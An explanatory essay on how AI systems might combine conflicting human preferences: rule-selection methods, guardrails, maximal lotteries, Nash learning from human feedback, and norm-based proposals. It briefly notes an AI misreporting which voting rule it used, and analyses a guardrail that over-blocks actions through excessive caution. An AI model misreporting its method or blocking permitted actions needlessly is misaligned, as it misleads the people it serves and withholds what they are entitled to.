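The philosopher Franz Dietrich proposed in 2005 that a group could make a legitimate decision without agreeing on a procedure. Each person names the procedure they think is right, which counts as one vote for the option that procedure selects, and the group adopts the option with the most votes. Suppose that of the 55 voters, 20 believe in plurality voting, 14 in electing the Condorcet winner, 12 in the Borda count and 9 in Coombs's method. Plurality voting has the most supporters and elects A, but E wins by 23 votes to A's 20 because E is both the Condorcet winner and the winner under Coombs's method.

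Dietrich's method is attractive when procedures tend to agree, as rules that use whole rankings usually do in real elections. Most people could then accept the result as right by their own standards. When procedures disagree, it amounts to a plurality vote in which each person's ballot goes to the outcome their favourite procedure selects. Somebody who considers plurality voting unfair could object to using it here.

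In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) allow people to state more general requirements, which can concern any combination of the preferences that go into a decision, the rule applied to them and the outcome. In one of their examples, a person wants a conference to choose its best paper by plurality voting, but would accept any rule if their own paper won.

In Voting by Axioms, which Abramowitz and Mattei adapt from earlier work, a group ranks such requirements and applies the first one that settles the outcome. Suppose the first requirement is that the rule must elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and the second is that the rule must be the Borda count. For the 55 ballots, the first requirement selects E. The hundred people have no Condorcet winner, so the second requirement applies and B gets the money. If the group reverses the order, the 55 ballots elect D. People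 who disagree about rules may well disagree about this order too.

The paper's main result is that a procedure built from requirements can violate them. The combined procedure in this example elects E from the 55 ballots, so it isn't the Borda count. When it funds B for the hundred people, it reaches the outcome that the second requirement implies without using the rule that the requirement specifies. No single rule could do better, because the Borda count doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner. People who care only about results won't mind, but if the hundred people had asked for a Borda count, an AI that told them it had used one would be deceiving them.

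### Choosing the most consistent rule

Berker and colleagues would choose the rule from the ballots themselves, without asking anyone which rule they favour. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, works as follows:

1. Split the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups separately, and count the pairs of options that its two rankings put in opposite orders. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as half.
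3. Repeat this for many splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average count.

One proposal is that the result of a good procedure shouldn't depend much on who happened to take part. Organisers of scientific conferences already reason this way. In 2014 and again in 2021, a large AI conference had two panels review the same papers. Each time, the panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers, and many people took this as a sign that the reviewing was arbitrary.

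Suppose a third of the voters rank three options a > b > c, a third a > c > b, and a third b > c > a. The candidate rules are plurality voting and a veto rule that ranks options by how few people put them last. Nobody puts c first, so under plurality voting, almost every split of the voters into two groups leaves c at the bottom in both, and only the order of a and b is likely to change. With at least six voters, the two groups' rankings disagree on average on at most about 1.3 of the three pairs. Under the veto rule, each option is last on equally many ballots overall. If one group has more ballots with a last than with b last, the other group has fewer, so each pair is either reversed or tied. The average disagreement is therefore at least 1.5 pairs, and the method picks plurality voting.

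Berker and colleagues tested the method on artificial ballots that scattered around a known true ranking. The rule that was the maximum-likelihood estimate for the noise model was also the most consistent, so the method would have found it without using the noise model. They also tried the method on 25 American city elections held under instant runoff. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave no disagreement across ten random splits, but it was not the same rule each time, and instant runoff was sometimes the least consistent. For proposals to use a telescope, ranking by average reviewer score produced 36% of the maximum possible disagreement, compared with 41% for ranking by each proposal's highest score.

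Methods for picking voting rules have their own impossibility theorems. Berker and colleagues prove that no method that treats voters alike can meet three reasonable conditions at once. The first is that reversing every ballot should reverse the chosen rule, so that plurality voting becomes the veto rule. The second is that the method should pick plurality voting when only first places carry information, because everything below them is evenly shuffled. The third is that if two groups of voters would each get the same rule, they should still get it when they merge. Berker and colleagues' own method meets the first two. An option can also drop in the final ranking after some voters move it up their ballots, because the change leads the method to pick a different rule. Such cases were typically rare in their experiments.

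Consistency is a sensible test when a small number of people stand in for a much larger group, as annotators do in RLHF. It is less useful when everyone is asked. If the hundred people's rankings were spread in the same proportions over eight billion people, the share holding each ranking would typically differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point between two random halves of humanity. In both halves, plurality voting would rank the projects A, B, C, and the Borda count would rank them B, A, C. Both rules would be perfectly consistent, so they would tie under this method. Berker and colleagues suggest breaking such ties with an order of priority among the rules, but choosing that order brings back the original dispute.

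A rule can also be consistent but unfair. One that always returned the same ranking, whatever people wanted, would be perfectly consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude it by allowing only rules that treat all options and all voters alike. Few people would object to that restriction, but some might object to additional ones, such as a requirement to protect minorities.

### Treating the rule as an unknown fact

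An AI with a good world model might treat the dispute like any other uncertainty, giving each rule a probability and updating on evidence, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence. The AI could observe that most people accept the Borda count once someone explains it, that countries using another rule have fewer riots after elections, or that a third rule picks the best RNA molecules. Each observation shows that a rule has a certain property. To treat that property as evidence that the rule reveals what humanity wants, the AI must also assume a link between the two, for example that the correct rule is whichever one people would accept after reflection, and it cannot get that assumption from the observations themselves.

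Suppose the AI somehow assigns a probability of 0.45 to plurality voting and 0.55 to the Borda count. To get one answer for the hundred people, it could average the projects' scores under the two rules. Projects A, B and C get 40, 35 and 25 votes under plurality voting, and 105, 110 and 85 points under the Borda count.

| Scale for the two rules | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and points as counted | 75.75 | 76.25 | 58.00 |
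| Each rule's lowest score 0, highest score 1 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0 |

With the same probabilities, B wins on the first scale and A wins on the second. This is the same problem as choosing units for Ann and Ben, but with rules instead of people. The result also depends on the probabilities, since A wins on the second scale only if plurality voting has a probability above 0.375. An average over rules is therefore a new aggregation rule, with weights and a scale that someone has chosen.

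Averaging causes less trouble for ordinary facts. If one theory of the weather gives a 20% chance of rain and another gives 40%, the numbers can be averaged because both are probabilities of the same event. Votes and Borda points measure different things, so they have no such common scale. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face the same problem, because moral theories often have no common unit of value. William MacAskill has suggested treating theories that only rank options as voters, weighted by how likely each is to be true, and combining their rankings with a Borda count. That is a reasonable way to act when one is unsure about ethics, but it can't settle a dispute about whether to use the Borda count, because it already assumes that rule.

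### Blocking what any plausible reading forbids

The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal is a more cautious way to handle disagreement. Bengio and colleagues describe the relevant risk as the probability that an action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of the safety rule.

Suppose an AI proposes to build a dam, and the safety rule forbids serious harm to people. On one reading, serious harm means death or injury. A second reading also covers the loss of a home, and a third covers the loss of a community's way of life. Let the limit be 0.01.

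| | Injury only | Homes | Way of life | Average risk | Decision by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.20 | | |
| First set of weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.022 | Block |
| Second set of weights | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.003 | Allow |

A guardrail that averaged over the readings would block the dam with the first set of weights and allow it with the second. Bengio and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on the weights. A guardrail using this test would block the dam in both cases, because the chance of violating at least one reading is at least 0.20.

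However, the test considers only readings that count as plausible. If the third one doesn't, the chance of violating either of the others is at most 0.005, and the guardrail allows the dam. In their 2024 paper on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues give a criterion for plausible theories, which can include interpretations of harm. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. If α is 0.05, the third reading stays in with the first set of weights, where its share is 0.1, and drops out with the second, where its share is 0.01. The guardrail's decision therefore still depends on the weights, as well as on the choice of α.

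The paper illustrates its reasoning with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee acts on the highest prediction of harm, it cannot underestimate the true risk. The argument is sound for a factual question, such as whether a dam will burst. But when communities disagree about what should count as harm, the committee may have no correct member, and giving each interpretation of harm a veto is then a way of combining what different people want.

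A guardrail that considers many theories can still be a good way to decide, particularly about irreversible actions, but it can forgo much of the reward. Bengio and colleagues ran a simulation in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain payoffs, some of which could set off an explosion. When the parameter α was close to 0, the guardrail considered many theories and rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem.

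Disagreement about values could make the problem worse because there are so many values to consider. Suppose each plausible reading has an independent 0.5% chance of ruling out any given action. A hundred readings would block 39% of actions, and a thousand would block 99%. Real readings overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but the number of vetoes still grows with the number of readings.

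Blocking an action can also be unsafe. If the town below the dam is running out of water, another plausible reading of the rule might count leaving it without a supply as serious harm, so both building the dam and not building it could exceed the limit. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail could point to the safest option or refer the case to humans. But the safest option may differ between readings, and the humans would need a way to decide.

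### Choosing by lottery

A group that can't agree on which option should win might agree to draw lots. Maximal lotteries, which the mathematician Peter Fishburn studied in the 1980s, do this in a way that respects majorities. One option's margin over another is the number of people who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every option is at least zero, so no option can be expected to beat it.

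For Ines, Jamal and Katya, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of one. The conditions are

against A: c − b ≥ 0

against B: a − c ≥ 0

against C: b − a ≥ 0.

So c is at least b, a is at least c, and b is at least a. All three must therefore be equal, and each project gets a one-third chance. This breaks the tie in the first section without favouring any person or project.

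A maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. With the 55 voters, it picks E, even though E beats D by only one vote. The hundred people have no Condorcet winner, because A beats B by 30 votes, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20. In that case, the maximal lottery gives A a 50% chance, B 20% and C 30%.

Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two kinds of consistency, one for merging groups of voters and the other for adding options that closely resemble existing ones. No rule that avoids chance can satisfy both. The second kind makes maximal lotteries appealing for language models, because near-copies cause trouble for reward models.

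Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies the idea to AI training. Instead of a reward model, the developer fits a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. Training then looks for a way of answering that people would prefer at least half the time to any alternative. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, and in the simplest version it is the maximal lottery over the possible answers. If the hundred people were comparing three answers to a prompt, the model would learn to give A half the time, C 30% of the time and B 20%. (In practice, developers also penalise the model for straying too far from its starting point, which changes these percentages.)

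A group that randomises must still choose a rule, because there is more than one way to randomise. A random dictatorship would give A, B and C chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. B is more likely than C under that lottery but less likely under the maximal lottery, so B's supporters have good reason to care which one the group adopts. Maximal lotteries also ignore how strongly people feel, which is a serious defect if Katya needs C to pay for surgery.

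Lotteries are easier to accept when a decision comes up repeatedly. A chatbot that gives different answers on different days will eventually give most people something they like. But humanity might face some decisions about powerful AI only once, and the losers of a single draw would have to live with the result permanently, even if they had a fair chance.

### Norms for each role

Everything so far assumes there should be one result for everyone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects that aim. It proposes that each AI system follow norms suited to its social role and negotiated by the people the system affects. A driverless car would follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant would follow standards of good assistance, including not harming others on its user's behalf.

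Their main argument is that people can agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Drivers agree to stop at red lights without agreeing on whose journey matters most. A system that follows norms also needs to know much less about people's preferences. Rival companies and governments also have more reason to adopt rules that benefit them all than to build an AI that serves humanity impartially.

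Negotiation doesn't do away with aggregation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a language model that could write copyrighted stories. They suggest that copyright holders could have a veto, even though most users might enjoy such a model. That may well be fair, but it is still a rule that lets a minority override a majority. Negotiating parties can also dispute what makes a result fair. Suppose one agreement would improve two groups' positions by 6 and 3 units, measured on a common scale, and another would improve both by 4. The mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems picks the agreement with the highest product of gains, here the first. Someone who gives priority to the group that gains less would pick the second.

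Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that the parties may fail to agree. They suggest that an AI could follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to, which would spare people the need to negotiate. A good world model might predict those norms if someone specified the starting positions and the conditions of the talks. Those details matter because a company that already owns most of the computers would hold out for more in some imagined negotiations than in others.

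In *A matter of principle?* (2025), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that alignment means treating people's claims fairly, and that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process and that developers can justify to everyone affected. Such justification is valuable because it gives people who lose a dispute a reason to accept the outcome. The proposal leaves open which processes are fair, and people with different values may disagree about that.

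*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions represent the reasons behind people's values. A ranking records only that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite. A system that also recorded that the first group cares about finding the truth and the second about people's dignity could look for a policy that serves both. This could shrink many disagreements before anyone votes. The paper describes the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

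### Separate models and fixed floors

Developers could also train different models for different groups. For the annotators in the last section who disagreed about secular and religious advice, two models would give everybody what they asked for. People could choose their own model, so nobody would have to sort them into groups. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to removing the need for an aggregation rule, and it works wherever one person's choice of model has little effect on others.

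Some critics think this gives preferences too much respect. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people's values often lead societies into corruption and decline, and that a negotiation among people with such values could end up endorsing them. They propose that an AI should aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. No preference could override these requirements, and people's differing values should shape the AI's behaviour only once they are met. The AI may not breach the limits to be more useful, but it can always satisfy them by refusing a request.

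A floor of this kind avoids some disputes about aggregation because it doesn't depend on users' approval. Experts can check a forecast against what happened. Kazeev and Phan also claim that the floor reflects what people want from AI when they think about it. Answers in the PRISM dataset give this claim some support, since truthfulness was the most common request, though people meant different things by it.

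Lawfulness is harder to separate from people's preferences, because legislatures make laws by voting. Kazeev and Phan reply that by lawfulness they mean the predictable and impartial application of rules, and they don't assume every law is just. Even so, an AI that follows local law will behave differently in different countries, partly because those countries combine their citizens' preferences in different ways.

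The floor also leaves most choices open. It would stop an AI from lying to the hundred people about what project A costs, but funding any of the three projects could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan accept this, writing that where people dispute the goal itself, choosing it is a legitimate trade-off between values, which the floor does not settle.

### Decisions that people have to share

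Role-specific norms and separate models work best when people can act independently of one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that disagreement becomes more dangerous when one group's AI seriously harms others. They hope the parties would negotiate to avoid at least the worst outcomes, perhaps by adopting minimal safety standards. That hope is reasonable for disasters nearly everyone wants to avoid, but it helps less with ordinary conflicts over things people share.

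Some shared things can be divided. During a power shortage, an AI that runs an electricity grid could cut off each district in turn, and a government could compensate the fishermen whose river it dams. People would still need to agree on how long each district goes without power and how much each fisherman receives, but amounts like these are easier to compromise on than an all-or-nothing choice.

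Other decisions can't be split. A gene drive is an engineered genetic change that spreads through a wild population, and scientists are studying whether one could suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The insects would not stop at the border of a country that had voted against releasing them. Even if each country's AI gave advice based on its citizens' values, and every AI respected the same floor, the countries would still have to make one decision about the release, by unanimous consent, majority vote or some other rule.
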